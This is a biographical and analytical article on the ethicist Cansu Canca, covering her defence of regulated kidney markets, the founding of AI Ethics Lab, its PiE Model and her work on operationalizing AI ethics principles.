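# Cansu Canca: from bioethics to AI Ethics Lab and Northeastern University

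## Education, posts in bioethics and the defence of kidney sales

Cansu Canca is a philosopher from Turkey who specialises in applied ethics, the study of what is right in particular practical cases. She founded AI Ethics Lab, a research and advisory group. She now directs the Responsible AI Practice at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI, where she works on how organisations can build and use AI systems in line with ethical and legal standards.

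### Training and posts

Canca earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy in 2005 and a master's in 2007, both at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, and a doctorate at the National University of Singapore in 2012. These dates come from *Cansu Canca*, a note by the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard Law School's centre for health law and bioethics, where she was a visiting scholar in 2012–2013 and again in autumn 2013. She also minored in film studies, hosted a radio show and worked for a national newspaper and a television channel. The National University of Singapore's *PhD Placement Record* gives the same year for her doctorate and the title of her thesis, *An Ethical Analysis of an Organ Market: In Defence of Buying and Selling Kidneys*.

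She held other short posts before or around the Harvard one. She was a visiting researcher in the medical ethics department of Osaka University and at Harvard's Program in Ethics and Health, and, according to the Petrie-Flom Center, an intern at the World Health Organization (WHO). She co-edited the spring 2010 newsletter of the WHO's Ethics and Health Unit, so the internship probably fell within her doctoral years. Later biographies from Northeastern University and her own AI Ethics Lab (*Founder + Director*) list the WHO among the places where she was an "ethics researcher". An intern may do research, so the two accounts need not conflict, but the earlier one gives her rank more exactly.

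While at Harvard Law School she also worked as a project coordinator for a research ethics programme covering Turkey and Central Asia. The Fogarty International Center, the global health arm of the US National Institutes of Health, funded the programme. In *Fogarty awards bioethics grants* (2012) the center announced five awards totalling $5.75 million over five years. One went to Children's Hospital Boston, so that Koç University's medical school in Istanbul could start the first systematic research ethics education in Turkey and later extend it to Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. According to the grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, trainees would take graduate courses, work towards a master's degree and gain practice with research ethics committees. These committees, also called ethics review boards or, in the United States, institutional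 review boards (IRBs), must approve research on human subjects before it starts.

Accounts of her next post, at the University of Hong Kong, differ more. The National University of Singapore describes her as a former postdoctoral fellow at both Harvard and Hong Kong. Northeastern University and AI Ethics Lab say she was on the full-time faculty in Hong Kong, while the CITI Program, which provides research ethics training, describes her as a lecturer there in its profile *Content Contributor Cansu Canca*. Sources from the time support the lectureship. The CUHK Centre for Bioethics' flyer for her June 2016 talk at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, *No Pressure, But Could We Have Your Organs?* (2016), lists her as Lecturer in Medical Ethics at the University of Hong Kong's medical faculty. The University of Hong Kong's institute for medical education had used the same title in its newsletter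 that April. A lecturer is normally a member of the faculty, so this is consistent with the Northeastern and AI Ethics Lab biographies, but they are the only sources for the post being full-time.

Most of this work belonged to population-level bioethics, the ethics of health decisions that affect whole groups, such as how to share out scarce treatment. *Canca, Cansu*, a speaker's biography from the physics laboratory CERN, lists resource allocation, research on human subjects and end-of-life decisions among the topics she worked on for more than a decade. That period must include her years as a student, since she received her doctorate in 2012 and was still teaching medical ethics in Hong Kong in 2016.

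Bioethicists usually reason about such cases with a few principles. Autonomy means that people should make their own informed choices about their bodies and lives. Beneficence means that actions should do good and, in the broad sense that Canca later adopts, avoid harm. Justice concerns who gets the benefits and who carries the burdens. These principles can conflict. For example, a rule that protects patients from a dangerous drug also overrides the patient who would knowingly take the risk. Canca uses all three principles again in her work on AI, and all three bear on whether people should be free to sell a kidney.

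### The case for a regulated market

Canca presented her answer on 14 November 2015 at the CUHK Centre for Bioethics' public forum in Hong Kong, *The Ethics of Sale of Human Organs* (2015), where Alastair Campbell also spoke on the subject. Her slides, *In Defense of a Market in Kidneys* (2015), begin with the shortage of organs. In the United States, 122,579 patients were then waiting for an organ, 101,283 of them for a kidney. In 2014, surgeons there performed 17,107 kidney transplants, and 8,094 patients waiting for a kidney died or became too sick to survive the operation. Worldwide, transplants covered about 15% of the waiting list. Between 5 and 10% of kidney transplants used organs from paid donors, although every country except Iran prohibited the trade.

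The argument relies heavily on two sets of medical figures available to Canca in 2015. After five years, 87% of patients with a kidney from a living donor were alive, compared with 73% of those with a kidney from a deceased donor. Survival was 49% on peritoneal dialysis, which filters the blood through the lining of the abdomen, and 40% on haemodialysis, which filters it through a machine. Donors' risk of dying in the first three months was 0.031%, about 3 in 10,000, with no long-term rise in deaths or illness. The donor figures come from people who gave a kidney, so they apply to sellers only if sellers get equally careful screening and aftercare.

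Canca grants that the illegal organ trade is immoral, since it involves deception, fraud and bad medical care and often leaves both parties worse off. The market she defends would require sellers' informed consent and give them legal protection and standard care before and after surgery. It could have a single buyer, which would allocate kidneys through the ordinary waiting list so that rich patients could not outbid poor ones.

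In her utilitarian argument, Canca weighs the total benefits and harms of the policy. Payment would very probably bring in more kidneys, so patients would wait less. Shorter waits lead to more successful transplants and fewer returns to the list. A larger pool also allows closer matches. Sellers would gain something too, and anyone who preferred to donate still could. Canca concludes that a ban is wrong because it blocks these benefits and lets the existing harm continue.

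This defence of kidney sales depends on supply going up. The "crowding out" objection is that it would not, because people may stop giving kidneys away once they have a price. Canca answers that donations from living people to strangers make up only 3% of living donations and 1% of all donations, so losing them would reduce supply only slightly, and that studies of incentives show payment can make up for such losses. Most living donors give to someone they know, and they would have the same reason to give as before unless the market supplied enough kidneys, in which case nobody would need theirs.

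That last step is a little too quick, because a brother who expects a bought kidney to be available within the year may hold back even while the list stays long. Price may also change what a gift means, as the philosopher Simon Rippon argued in *Imposing options on people in poverty* (2014). When kidneys can be bought, giving one saves the recipient an expense, where before it saved a life. Rippon cites Richard Titmuss's comparison of blood donation systems, in which paying for blood seemed to reduce the supply, and later experiments with a similar result. But giving a pint of blood to a stranger is very different from giving a kidney to a sister, and the size of the effect for kidneys remains uncertain.

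Some opponents of kidney sales value altruism for its own sake, believe it holds society together, and fear that commerce would destroy it. Canca asks whether preserving altruism justifies letting patients die. She suggests that a truly altruistic person would still care about the sick if sales were allowed, and that it is odd to protect a virtue that depends on other people being at risk of death. She also notes that we don't insist that people receive food or health care only as gifts. The comparison is fair up to a point, but an opponent could accept a market in food and still think that body parts are different.

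The objection from justice is that poor people would sell their kidneys to the better-off. Canca replies that access depends on how a country designs its health system, and cites studies suggesting that patients whom the present system covers for dialysis or a transplant could remain covered. She adds that the donation system is also unfair, because a patient's survival can depend on having a large and generous circle of relatives and friends, and that a bigger pool of kidneys would give minority patients better matches. These replies concern who receives kidneys. She addresses the objection that the operations would fall mainly on poor people under autonomy.

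Canca argues that respect for autonomy covers both the patient who needs a kidney and the person who wants to sell one, and that it requires the state to let them trade. Since an illegal market already exists, she argues, a state that values the autonomy of buyers and sellers should regulate the trade and protect them. One objection is that extreme poverty leaves sellers no real choice. Canca responds by asking whether every act a person would refuse in better circumstances is coerced. If so, the same objection would rule out many unpleasant jobs and much military enlistment. She considers the surgical risk comparable to that of logging or fishing, and asks whether a poor seller is under more coercion than a donor whose relative will otherwise die. She also argues that forbidding the poor to do something the rich would never want to do may marginalize them further.

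The third argument relies on Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Canca argues that when rational and informed people trade voluntarily, each treats the other as an end, because the buyer respects a goal that the seller has rationally set and the seller helps to save a life. Critics say that the sale turns people into replaceable objects and offends their dignity. She reads Kant as asking us to respect the capacity for reason and morality, which losing a kidney does not reduce. Donation also treats kidneys as replaceable, most plainly in exchange chains, the longest of which had involved 34 kidneys, where each patient's relative gives to a stranger.

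Canca concludes that a ban is morally impermissible if transplants have a high success rate and regulation can ensure, within reason, that participants act rationally, voluntarily and with full information. Under those conditions, she argues, a ban fails on benefit, autonomy and respect for persons. Because participation must be voluntary, the Kantian argument depends on how the dispute over coercion is resolved. If poverty makes a sale involuntary, the argument does not apply to it.

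### Coercive offers

Her work on the subject came to focus on coercion. In her June 2016 talk for the CUHK Centre for Bioethics, she discussed two policies that critics reject as coercive: a regulated market in organs from living people, and the mandatory removal of organs from the dead, regardless of their or their families' wishes. She argued that both objections rest on weak concepts and, if taken seriously, would restrict autonomy even more.

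Canca made a fuller case for the market in her 2017 paper "On Coercive Offers", in the *International Journal of Applied Philosophy*. A coercive offer is said to undermine free choice because the person's circumstances leave no acceptable alternative. Canca starts from the reply to the coercion objection by Mark Cherry, a libertarian philosopher whose book *Kidney for Sale by Owner* defends organ markets. She thinks opponents of the market can argue consistently from coercion only if they assume that the state has a duty to meet its citizens' basic needs.

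The example of a highwayman who offers "your money or your life", which Rippon also uses, shows why the argument would need that assumption. The highwayman coerces the traveller because the traveller already has a right to both. Someone who offers money for a kidney takes nothing away from the seller. To call that offer coercive, one must claim that the seller was already entitled to food and shelter without it, and that somebody is wrongly withholding them.

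Canca then argues that the argument from coercion fails to justify banning the market, whether or not the state does its duty. If it does, no citizens are so desperate that they must sell, so the market coerces nobody and a ban on grounds of coercion is redundant. The state's duty of care also extends to people with failing kidneys, which supports allowing a market. If the state neglects its duty, some offers may be coercive, but a ban does not feed or house anyone. It leaves poor people with the same needs and one fewer option, which further limits their autonomy.

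The argument for allowing kidney sales is strong against people who want a ban but offer the poor no alternative. Its weak point is the idea that taking an option away from people in need always makes them less free.

### Rippon's objections and Semrau's replies

Rippon had attacked that idea three years earlier, arguing that losing one's best option does not always make one worse off. Defenders of organ sales often argue that people who would sell a kidney see selling as their best option, so taking it away makes them worse off in their own eyes, and doing so for their own good is paternalistic. Rippon calls this the Laissez-Choisir ("let them choose") Argument. A cashier on the night shift at a rural filling station is safer without a key to the safe, since a robber gains nothing by threatening someone who cannot open it. Similarly, a poor person might be better off selling a kidney than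 refusing to sell while a market exists, but best off if there were no market.

The harm comes from what other people can demand. At present no landlord can reasonably blame a tenant for failing to sell a kidney to pay the rent. If sales were legal, landlords, lenders and relatives could reasonably blame people for not selling, and Rippon wonders whether the poor would still qualify for bankruptcy protection or public assistance if they still had a kidney to sell. He considers pressure to undergo surgery worse than the ordinary pressure to sell labour or furniture, because the operation carries a risk that would fall unfairly on the poor, and because people have a special interest in controlling what others do to their bodies.

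Luke Semrau, then at Vanderbilt University, replied in *The best argument against kidney sales fails* (2015) that Rippon had conflated two kinds of pressure. A lender may demand that a debtor sell a kidney, which Semrau calls "pressure to vend", or may demand money, which the debtor may decide is best raised by selling a kidney. Semrau calls the second "pressure with the option to vend". Only a demand for the kidney raises Rippon's worry about bodily control. A ban would end that demand, but it would only remove one way of meeting a demand for money. Semrau's position on this point is close to what Canca says about a failing state.

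Semrau also argued that lenders would rarely press debtors to sell a kidney. He defends a scheme in which a single government agency buys kidneys at a fixed price, perhaps $100,000, and only from people in the same region as the recipients. About 35,000 people joined the US waiting list in 2012, and if bought kidneys met all of that demand, about 1 person in 9,000 would sell each year. A lender could hardly count on a debtor being one of them, so threatening the debtor would seldom be worthwhile. Semrau contrasts this with Chennai in India, where 96% of the sellers in one study had sold to relieve debt, and where people in poor districts supply kidneys to patients from elsewhere. However, his estimate covers only one year. Over forty years, roughly 1 person in 225 would sell, and the share would be higher among the poor if most sellers were poor.

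BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reported on work by Julian Koplin, who notes that kidney sellers in Iran's legal market and in black markets elsewhere have described pressure from moneylenders, husbands and other relatives. Semrau replied in *Understanding choice, pressure and markets in kidneys* that Koplin had misunderstood his distinction and was too pessimistic about regulation. But a husband who tells his wife to sell a kidney is applying the kind of pressure that Semrau agrees is harmful. He cannot answer such cases with the distinction, so he has to rely on his safeguards, including a waiting period and a discreet way for an unwilling candidate to fail the screening.

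In *Organ Markets and Disrespectful Demands* (2017), which appeared in the same journal issue as Canca's paper, Rippon accepted that he had overstated his earlier claim of widespread harm, because a market of the size Semrau describes would not affect most poor people. He argued instead that buyers would wrong the people who did sell. Suppose a man could save a drowning woman, but only at such risk to himself that he has no duty to try. He offers to rescue her if she irrevocably agrees to give up a kidney. She is better off accepting, and the kidney may save a patient's life, but he still wrongs her by making the demand.

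Rippon limits this to sellers whose only alternatives are also things nobody should be pressured to do, such as dangerous sweatshop work or prostitution. A graduate who could repay a student loan by working in a shop but prefers to sell a kidney is not wronged in this way.

Rippon disputes Cherry's and Semrau's arguments in his paper and does not address Canca's dilemma. But his objection does not depend on coercion, so it could hold even if Canca is right about coercion. In another of his examples, the racist members of a private golf club admit non-white golfers only in exchange for a kidney. Nobody has a right to join the club, so the offer is hard to call coercive, but it still insults the people who receive it.

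Canca and Rippon come close to agreeing about states that secure decent alternatives for everyone. There, coercion disappears on Canca's account, and the demands Rippon considers disrespectful mostly disappear too. They disagree about states that don't secure such alternatives, where Canca sees a ban as one more constraint on the poor. Rippon replies that a law covers many cases at once, and that a rule against cruel bargains may push people to help on better terms. This is a guess about behaviour, and he claims only a prima facie case for a ban, which other considerations could outweigh. He says it would be premature to conclude that states should prohibit the market.

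In *Kidney Sales and Disrespectful Demands* (2024), Semrau objects, among other things, that Rippon's account condemns donation as much as sale, which recalls Canca's question in 2015 about whether a seller is under more coercion than a donor. This objection is hard for Rippon to answer, because a patient's family can put as much pressure on a sibling as any creditor could. Canca's argument about the failing state relies on the claim that a ban wrongs the poor by removing their best option, which is also still disputed. In *Distributive justice, best options, and organ markets*, Andreas Albertsen of Aarhus University questions how much losing that option matters morally.

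The disagreement is partly about who would in fact sell a kidney. Rippon accepts that his objection would no longer apply if enough people with decent alternatives would sell, because a market could then do without desperate sellers. Semrau expects a price of $100,000 to attract people well beyond the poor. Rippon reads the limited evidence from Iran and the black markets as showing that most sellers have been in dire circumstances and saw the sale as a last resort.

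## The move to AI and the founding of AI Ethics Lab

When "On Coercive Offers" appeared in 2017, Canca was already turning to artificial intelligence. In a 2024 Northeastern University interview, *What do corporations need to ethically implement AI?*, she explained why. Her early work had concerned patients, physicians and insurance programmes. Then AI systems arrived in health care and began making predictions and allocating resources. She calls these "very value-laden decisions" and says that nobody really knows how the systems work.

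The question was familiar to her, since resource allocation had been one of her topics in bioethics. Suppose a hospital has enough nurses to visit fifty patients at home after discharge and uses software to choose the patients. The software could pick those who are sickest, those a visit would help most, or those whose readmission would cost the hospital most. Each rule favours different people, and whoever decides what the software should predict also chooses a rule, perhaps without noticing.

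Canca assumed that other ethicists were already working on AI ethics. She found lawyers and AI scientists, but no group that approached it from philosophy and worked with industry in practice. In Building AI Boston's podcast interview *The Ethical AI Puzzle with guest Cansu Canca* (2026), she recalled having to explain what AI ethics meant when she first contacted companies. She also acknowledged that individuals around the world had long done good work on it, so the gap she saw was in practical work with companies. An earlier podcast, AI and You's *Guest* (2022), also covered her move from medical ethics and companies' experience of working with her.

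### Voice assistants and machine learning

Canca wrote posts for Bill of Health, the Petrie-Flom Center's blog, during the years of this change. *Voice Assistants, Health, and Ethical Design*, from August 2017, followed up a study in the medical journal JAMA, which had found that voice assistants responded inadequately to most statements such as "I was raped" or "I am depressed". She tried Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant on smoking and dating violence. Alexa did not recognize either topic. Siri responded to talk of quitting smoking with directions to nearby tobacco shops, and to talk of abuse by suggesting that the user contact the abusive partner. Google Assistant defaulted to web searches, and the results were not very helpful.

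In the second part of the post, Canca used three moral theories to examine whether anyone has a duty to do better. A utilitarian engineer would decide case by case whether a feature helps users without badly damaging an otherwise useful product. For a Kantian, helping users is an "imperfect" duty, which engineers must adopt but may fulfil flexibly, unlike the duty not to deceive. Under virtue ethics, engineers should take their effect on people's lives seriously and use good judgment. She concluded that all three theories support only a "loose" obligation, and that an engineer deserves blame only for completely disregarding users' well-being. Companies have a similarly loose obligation, but they act wrongly if their incentives reward neglect and punish concern.

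This conclusion is mild given what she had found, since directing someone back to an abusive partner looks more like causing harm than failing to help, and most moral theories are stricter about harm. Her point about incentives was more important for her later work because it moved responsibility from the individual engineer to how a company is organised. She also argued that the obligation grows once somebody points out an efficient improvement, so researchers, journalists and the public share the job of looking for such improvements.

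A year later, in *Machine Learning as the Enemy of Science?*, Canca (2018) rejected the worry that machine learning would predict so well that it made the scientific method superfluous. Her example was software that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. She argued that a physician cannot act on such a prediction without knowing why the patient will probably come back, so the prediction gives health scientists a new observation to explain. She added that such observations could help to correct prejudice. A scientist who thinks of women as "whiny" may miss signs that they are getting the wrong dose of a drug, but a pattern in the data is harder to ignore. She granted that unchecked algorithms can also amplify bias.

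She understates how useful a prediction can be by itself. A hospital can call or visit high-risk patients without knowing why they are at risk. But it must then decide who gets the visits, the kind of allocation problem that had drawn her to AI.

### The Lab and its work

Canca says she started AI Ethics Lab in 2017, and the Lab also dates its activity from then. Some accounts give late 2016, which would fit if preparations took a few months. *In healthcare, ethical AI is a life-or-death issue*, in Becker's Hospital Review, placed the Lab in Boston and Istanbul, while the Lab says it is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, next to Boston.

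In January 2018 AI Ethics Lab held its first Istanbul working group, with lawyers and engineers, in collaboration with the Turkish AI initiative TRAI. It ran a workshop on image searches in Boston that May and again in Istanbul in August. Searches for "professor" or "CEO" brought up overwhelmingly white men, well beyond their actual share of those jobs. The Lab had participants set out the ethical problem and the principles behind it before looking for a technically feasible solution.

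The Lab brings together philosophers, computer scientists, practising lawyers and legal scholars. Laura Haaber Ihle, one of Canca's regular collaborators, ran the image-search workshop with her in London in September 2018. By 2020 the Lab listed Ihle as an associate research fellow who also worked at Harvard.

The Lab's consulting side sells organisations a roadmap, a strategy, ethical analysis and training. Its research side, which the Lab calls an "independent center", covers topics ranging from research ethics in AI to global guidelines. In 2019 members of the Lab and two Harvard centres published a research agenda for AI health coaches, programs that guide people towards healthier lives. Ihle and Canca wrote a book chapter on an episode of the TV series *Black Mirror* in which people can block one another from sight. The chapter, which AI Ethics Lab developed from a workshop, deals with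 the tension between privacy and access to information. During the COVID-19 pandemic the Lab advised the winning projects of Coronathon Turkey on ethics.

The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab is a separate organisation, despite the shared name. Nathan C. Walker, who teaches First Amendment law and human rights, founded it at Rutgers University–Camden in New Jersey, where it is part of the Department of Philosophy and Religion.

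### The case against review boards

Canca argued against ethics review boards for AI before she had a full alternative to offer. In June 2017 she gave a talk in Zagreb called "RECs for AI: An Unintelligent Choice" (RECs are research ethics committees). AI Ethics Lab lists a version with the American term, "IRBs for AI", at a robotics symposium in the United Arab Emirates in February 2018. She gave it again at Middle East Technical University that November and at Oxford a year later.

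Canca made this argument most fully in writing in *A New Model for AI Ethics in R&D*, a 2019 Forbes article. Biomedical research acquired its principles and review boards in reaction to abuses that ran from the Second World War into the 1970s. Canca argues that people in AI were copying this arrangement without asking whether it worked. As evidence, she cites five principles that AI4People, a European initiative, distilled from 47 proposals. Four came from bioethics: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. She regards the fifth, explicability, as only a means to the other four. She traces all four bioethical principles to the Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of research ethics, but that report lists three and treats avoiding harm as part of beneficence.

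Canca objects that a list of principles does not settle conflicts between them. Suppose a life-saving diagnostic tool needs large amounts of personal data. Autonomy requires patients' consent, while beneficence favours building the tool quickly, even without consent. A board with only an unranked list cannot decide which principle should give way. She also objects to the power of boards, which work at a distance from researchers and typically face no appeals or oversight. She thinks this treats researchers as untrustworthy and concentrates on blocking bad projects when it could be improving good ones.

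These faults are real, but they are at least as good a reason to reform boards as to replace them. An institution could rank its principles or create an appeals panel. US federal rules already require a board that rejects a study to give its reasons and let the researcher respond, although no other official may then approve the study. Any ethicist who joined the project team would also face the conflict between consent and speed.

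Others share her doubts about fit. The Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities at Oxford, announcing a workshop on the subject, noted concerns that committees built for clinical trials do not suit AI projects, which are far from the clinic and do not easily fit the usual idea of a "human subject". Friesen and colleagues (2021), in *Governing AI-driven health research*, also examined the boards' difficulties, but recommended adapting the boards to oversee health research that uses AI. They wanted members to have clear authority over approval and to decide transparently, according to Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*.

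Canca helped write training on AI and human subjects research for the CITI Program in 2020, and AI Ethics Lab lists a talk the following year at the conference of PRIM&R, an association for people who oversee research. So she probably objects less to the traditional work of review boards than to using them as the main way to govern AI development.

### How the PiE Model works

The Lab's alternative is the PiE ("puzzle-solving in ethics") Model, which it developed and began to use in 2018. AI Ethics Lab's *The PiE Model* contrasts "ethics policing" with "ethics integration". In ethics policing, someone outside a project reviews it and approves or rejects it. In ethics integration, ethicists work with developers throughout a project and solve ethical questions as they come up.

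The word "puzzle" reflects Canca's view that people often do not know the right answer and have to work it out. Some researchers ask her why they need to talk to an ethicist, as if she doubted their character. She tells them it isn't personal, because choosing a data set or a definition of fairness is hard for anyone. The Lab also prefers "puzzle" to "problem" because it wants to give ethical opportunities as much weight as risks.

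The model has four parts, which are also the Lab's four services:

- The roadmap assesses how ready the organisation is and produces a plan for its ethical needs.
- The strategy sets up guidelines, procedures and a governance structure for difficult questions that keep coming back.
- The analysis looks for the ethical puzzles in a particular product or project and finds solutions.
- The training prepares those who build, deploy or manage the technology to act as "first responders" who notice ethical issues.

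In her Forbes article, Canca works through the last three using the example of an AI health coach. The coach collects health information around the clock from wearable devices, social media and a home assistant, asks users about their goals and weaknesses, and then gives them advice.

The program's developers would learn in their training to spot what could go wrong. Insurers and employers would want the intimate data about its users, and they may not have the users' interests in mind. A program good at changing behaviour could also manipulate people, and if its training data included too few women or members of some racial groups, it could make more errors for them.

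Ethicists would then join the team to turn these concerns into design decisions. They would ask how to obtain informed consent to both the data sharing and the coaching, how to weigh a user's preferences against public health, and when a nudge that helps somebody exercise starts to override their own choices. The example shows where in the model these questions would come up and who would work on them, but the article does not answer them.

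Some questions concern the whole company, such as whether to sell the coach to aggressive businesses or to oppressive governments that could use the data against individuals. Canca would have an ethics team that includes people from other departments set a policy on this. She accepts that such questions may have several right answers, but thinks a company still has to choose one to avoid deep inconsistencies.

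She compares this way of working to public health, where officials facing an epidemic cannot wait for a perfect model. In the 2026 podcast she said that ethicists will sometimes be wrong and should monitor the result and try again. She expects others to correct them once they publish their results, "hopefully", but much of what consultants do for companies stays confidential.

### Paid advice and the power to stop a project

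Under PiE, ethicists cannot refuse a project as a review board can. Canca would place them on project teams as employees or consultants, whom the company pays and can let go. A consultant who often tells clients to drop profitable products may struggle to find work. Review boards have a similar problem, since universities appoint their own and commercial boards charge the companies whose studies they review. But the law requires a board's approval for much research on human subjects, while a company is usually free to ignore its ethicists' advice.

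Canca does not answer this objection directly in the article, but she later argued in the 2026 podcast that ethics and business interests seldom conflict. A bank, for example, wants its software to find every customer who qualifies for a loan. If past discrimination has distorted the data, the software will miss good customers, so making it fairer also makes it work better. This argument is persuasive when the unfairness is a mistake that costs the company money, but less so when the harm is profitable, as it could be if the maker of the health coach sold its data to insurers.

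She also said that academics can be impartial because universities have no product to sell. This argument applies better to her work at Northeastern than to her work at the Lab, which sells its services. She told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that most companies still treat ethics almost as a part of communications and public relations. If so, some companies that hire an ethicist will mainly want the reputation that comes with it, and an adviser without a veto can do little about that except resign.

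A firm could partly remedy this problem by adopting a rule, as part of its ethics strategy, that certain findings stop a release. But the firm's leaders could later repeal the rule, and outsiders might never know. Friesen complained that many of the tech industry's own review boards are "advisory, internal, and hidden from public view", and the same could be true of an ethicist on a project team.

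The two approaches could be combined, with ethicists on the team for everyday design questions and an independent board to stop the most dangerous projects. Canca's article is compatible with this, since it concludes that AI ethics needs more than a board. Canca argues for PiE in the article, as the Lab does in its own description, but neither text reports results from clients or cites an outside evaluation. The most useful evidence would be cases in which a client rejected the ethicists' advice, but clients have the most reason to keep those cases private.

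## Her account of AI ethics principles

Canca criticized review boards on the grounds that an unranked list of principles cannot settle a conflict. She proposed a partial ranking in *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles* (Canca, 2020), published in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Lists of values for AI had multiplied by then, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* calls the years from about 2015 to 2020 the era of "AI Principles".

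### Core and instrumental principles

When Canca wrote the paper in spring 2020, organisations had published more than 100 sets of AI principles. She argues that most were too vague to guide practice and that many mixed core principles with instrumental ones without explaining how the two relate.

A core principle expresses an intrinsic value, something valuable in itself. Canca names the three familiar from bioethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence and justice. An instrumental principle concerns something that people value only because it protects or promotes an intrinsic value. She argues that transparency matters only because it lets people understand, question and audit the systems that affect them, which serves autonomy and justice. Accountability serves justice by assigning responsibility and prevents harm by deterring people from causing it.

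Canca concludes that instrumental principles are interchangeable, so a team can drop one if another serves the core principles better. Her example is explainability, the ability to understand how a system reaches its result. Software that helps judges set bail needs it, because judges and defendants must be able to engage with the system and check that it is fair. It is not needed in software that optimises a car's energy use, where drivers need to know what the software does and whether it is safe, and developers can ensure safety by rigorous testing. If explainability would make the car less safe, developers should give it up, and Canca sees no deep dilemma in that.

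Core principles cannot be set aside so easily. Canca returns to the conflict between consent and speed from her Forbes article, using the example of an AI system that must accurately diagnose a dangerous, highly contagious disease. She says that principles cannot resolve this conflict and that the developers should bring in an ethics expert.

On her account, this conflict also begins between two instrumental principles, consent and accuracy. It becomes a conflict between autonomy and avoiding harm because nothing else protects the patients' autonomy as well as consent does. AI Ethics Lab's *A Guide to the Dynamics of AI Principles* (2020) states flatly that a clash between instrumental principles is not a dilemma. That is true only when a good substitute exists, and a developer has to examine the case to find out.

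### Counting the principles

The guide accompanies Dynamics of AI Principles, an online toolbox that the Lab released in February 2020. K. Yasemin Usta, Dima Al-Qutub and Oğuz Kartöz built it with Canca, who led the project and did the analysis. Users can sort the published documents on a map by region, date and type of organisation, read summaries and compare key points. The team also grouped the principles in these documents under the core principles.

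In the first version of its guide, AI Ethics Lab reported that about 25–30% of all principles concerned autonomy, 33–36% harm and benefit, and 36–42% justice. That version had four core principles because it separated avoiding harm from doing good. The Lab merged those two in June 2020 and revised the range for harm and benefit to 32–34% and the range for justice to 36–41%. These counts date from 2020, and *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) later covered 200 guidelines.

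Canca calls the distribution "surprisingly balanced" across industries and regions. That is generous, since justice may have more than one and a half times autonomy's share. She attributes the difference to justice being a more general idea. The shares also depend on how the team counted entries that belong to more than one category. AI Ethics Lab's toolbox page puts explicability under autonomy, harm, benefit and justice, and privacy under both autonomy and harm.

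Autonomy was less prominent in an earlier count. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found transparency in 73 of 84 documents, justice or fairness in 68, privacy in 47, and freedom or autonomy in only 34. They counted how many documents mentioned each value, whereas Canca's team asked what each principle was for. Autonomy is probably more prominent in her count because it includes privacy and much of transparency.

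Her premise that the lists gave little practical guidance is better supported. Only 2% of the 200 guidelines in the 2022 review recommended practical methods, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*.

### How the Box works

The Box, which the Lab added in June 2020, turns the scheme into a checklist for developers and designers. In AI Ethics Lab's *What is the Box?*, the Lab links each core principle to the instrumental ones that mainly serve it:

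| Core principle | Instrumental principles |
|---|---|
| Respect autonomy | Human control, transparency, explainability, information, agency, consent, privacy |
| Avoid harm and do good | Accuracy, reliability, security, safety, well-being, impact, efficiency |
| Ensure justice | Distribution of burdens and benefits, equality, non-discrimination, protecting the vulnerable, accountability, contestability |

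Users set a slider for each instrumental principle, from "none" to "high", to rate how well the technology satisfies it, and switch off any principles that do not apply. The display then shows where the technology is weak.

The Lab gives the example of a hiring algorithm for a large technology firm. The software scores CVs, and the human resources department sees only those that score above a threshold. The developers train it on the firm's past hiring decisions. They know that men have always dominated the firm's leadership, so they hide each applicant's gender from the software.

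The Lab gives this system low scores for transparency, explainability and human control because neither the applicants nor the department can tell how it works or where it fails. The system gets average scores for well-being and impact. It scores low on justice because the old data are probably biased against women and hiding gender is unlikely to fix that. Applicants also have no way to appeal. The Lab says such a result is only the start of an ethics analysis and that solving the problems may take technical, design or ethics experts.

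The example also shows how much the Box depends on its users. Developers who believed that hiding gender had removed the bias would give their system a high score for non-discrimination. They rate their own work, and the scale would not reveal their mistake.

The toolbox guide's second example is Google Duplex, which books appointments by telephone in a natural-sounding voice. The Lab first sorts Google's seven AI principles under the three core ones, and only privacy falls under autonomy. It then uses Google's principles to list concerns about Duplex, such as scams and the need to understand diverse ways of speaking. Finally, it looks for what is missing and adds agency, the risk to social trust, and transparency, so that people know they are talking to a machine.

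Google presented Duplex in May 2018 and published its principles that June. The Lab says that Google announced the principles in March and then neglected them when it presented Duplex. The episode cannot show this, because the principles had not yet been published, but the exercise does reveal a gap in them.

### Human rights as an alternative

Some people hoped to avoid such disputes by replacing ethics with human rights. They argued that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights offers a clear framework that everyone accepts and that leads to binding law, whereas ethics is subjective, disputed and dependent on goodwill. Canca (2019) answered them in *AI & Global Governance*, an essay for the United Nations University.

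Canca replies that people agree about ethics too, as long as the discussion stays general. Almost everyone values health, justice and self-government. Disagreement starts when these values conflict, and she argues that the Declaration does not help resolve those conflicts. For example, diagnostic AI may serve the right to life but burden the right to privacy. If engineers can build it without violating privacy, ethics and human rights lead to the same conclusion. Otherwise, the Declaration does not specify how much privacy to give up, and national laws differ.

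Canca says moral theories can take the reasoning further. A utilitarian would look for the balance that does the least harm overall. A Kantian would ask what privacy requires when only sophisticated methods could trace data back to a person. A theorist of justice would examine the effects on different parts of society. Canca accepts that this may leave several justifiable answers, and she still recommends the Declaration as a way to start looking for problems.

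She is right about the text of the Declaration alone, but human rights law also includes binding treaties that stand between the Declaration and national law, and courts have long experience deciding when a state may limit a right. They ask whether the limit has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and whether it is necessary and proportionate. This test leaves room for judgment, but so does choosing between utilitarian and Kantian reasoning. Chatham House, a policy institute, takes the more moderate view that ethics and human rights complement each other and neither can replace the other.

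### The contact-tracing essay

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Canca (2020) argued in *Why 'Mandatory Privacy-Preserving Digital Contact Tracing' is the Ethical Measure against COVID-19* that governments should require everyone to use a contact-tracing app, provided that its design made it technically impossible to abuse the data.

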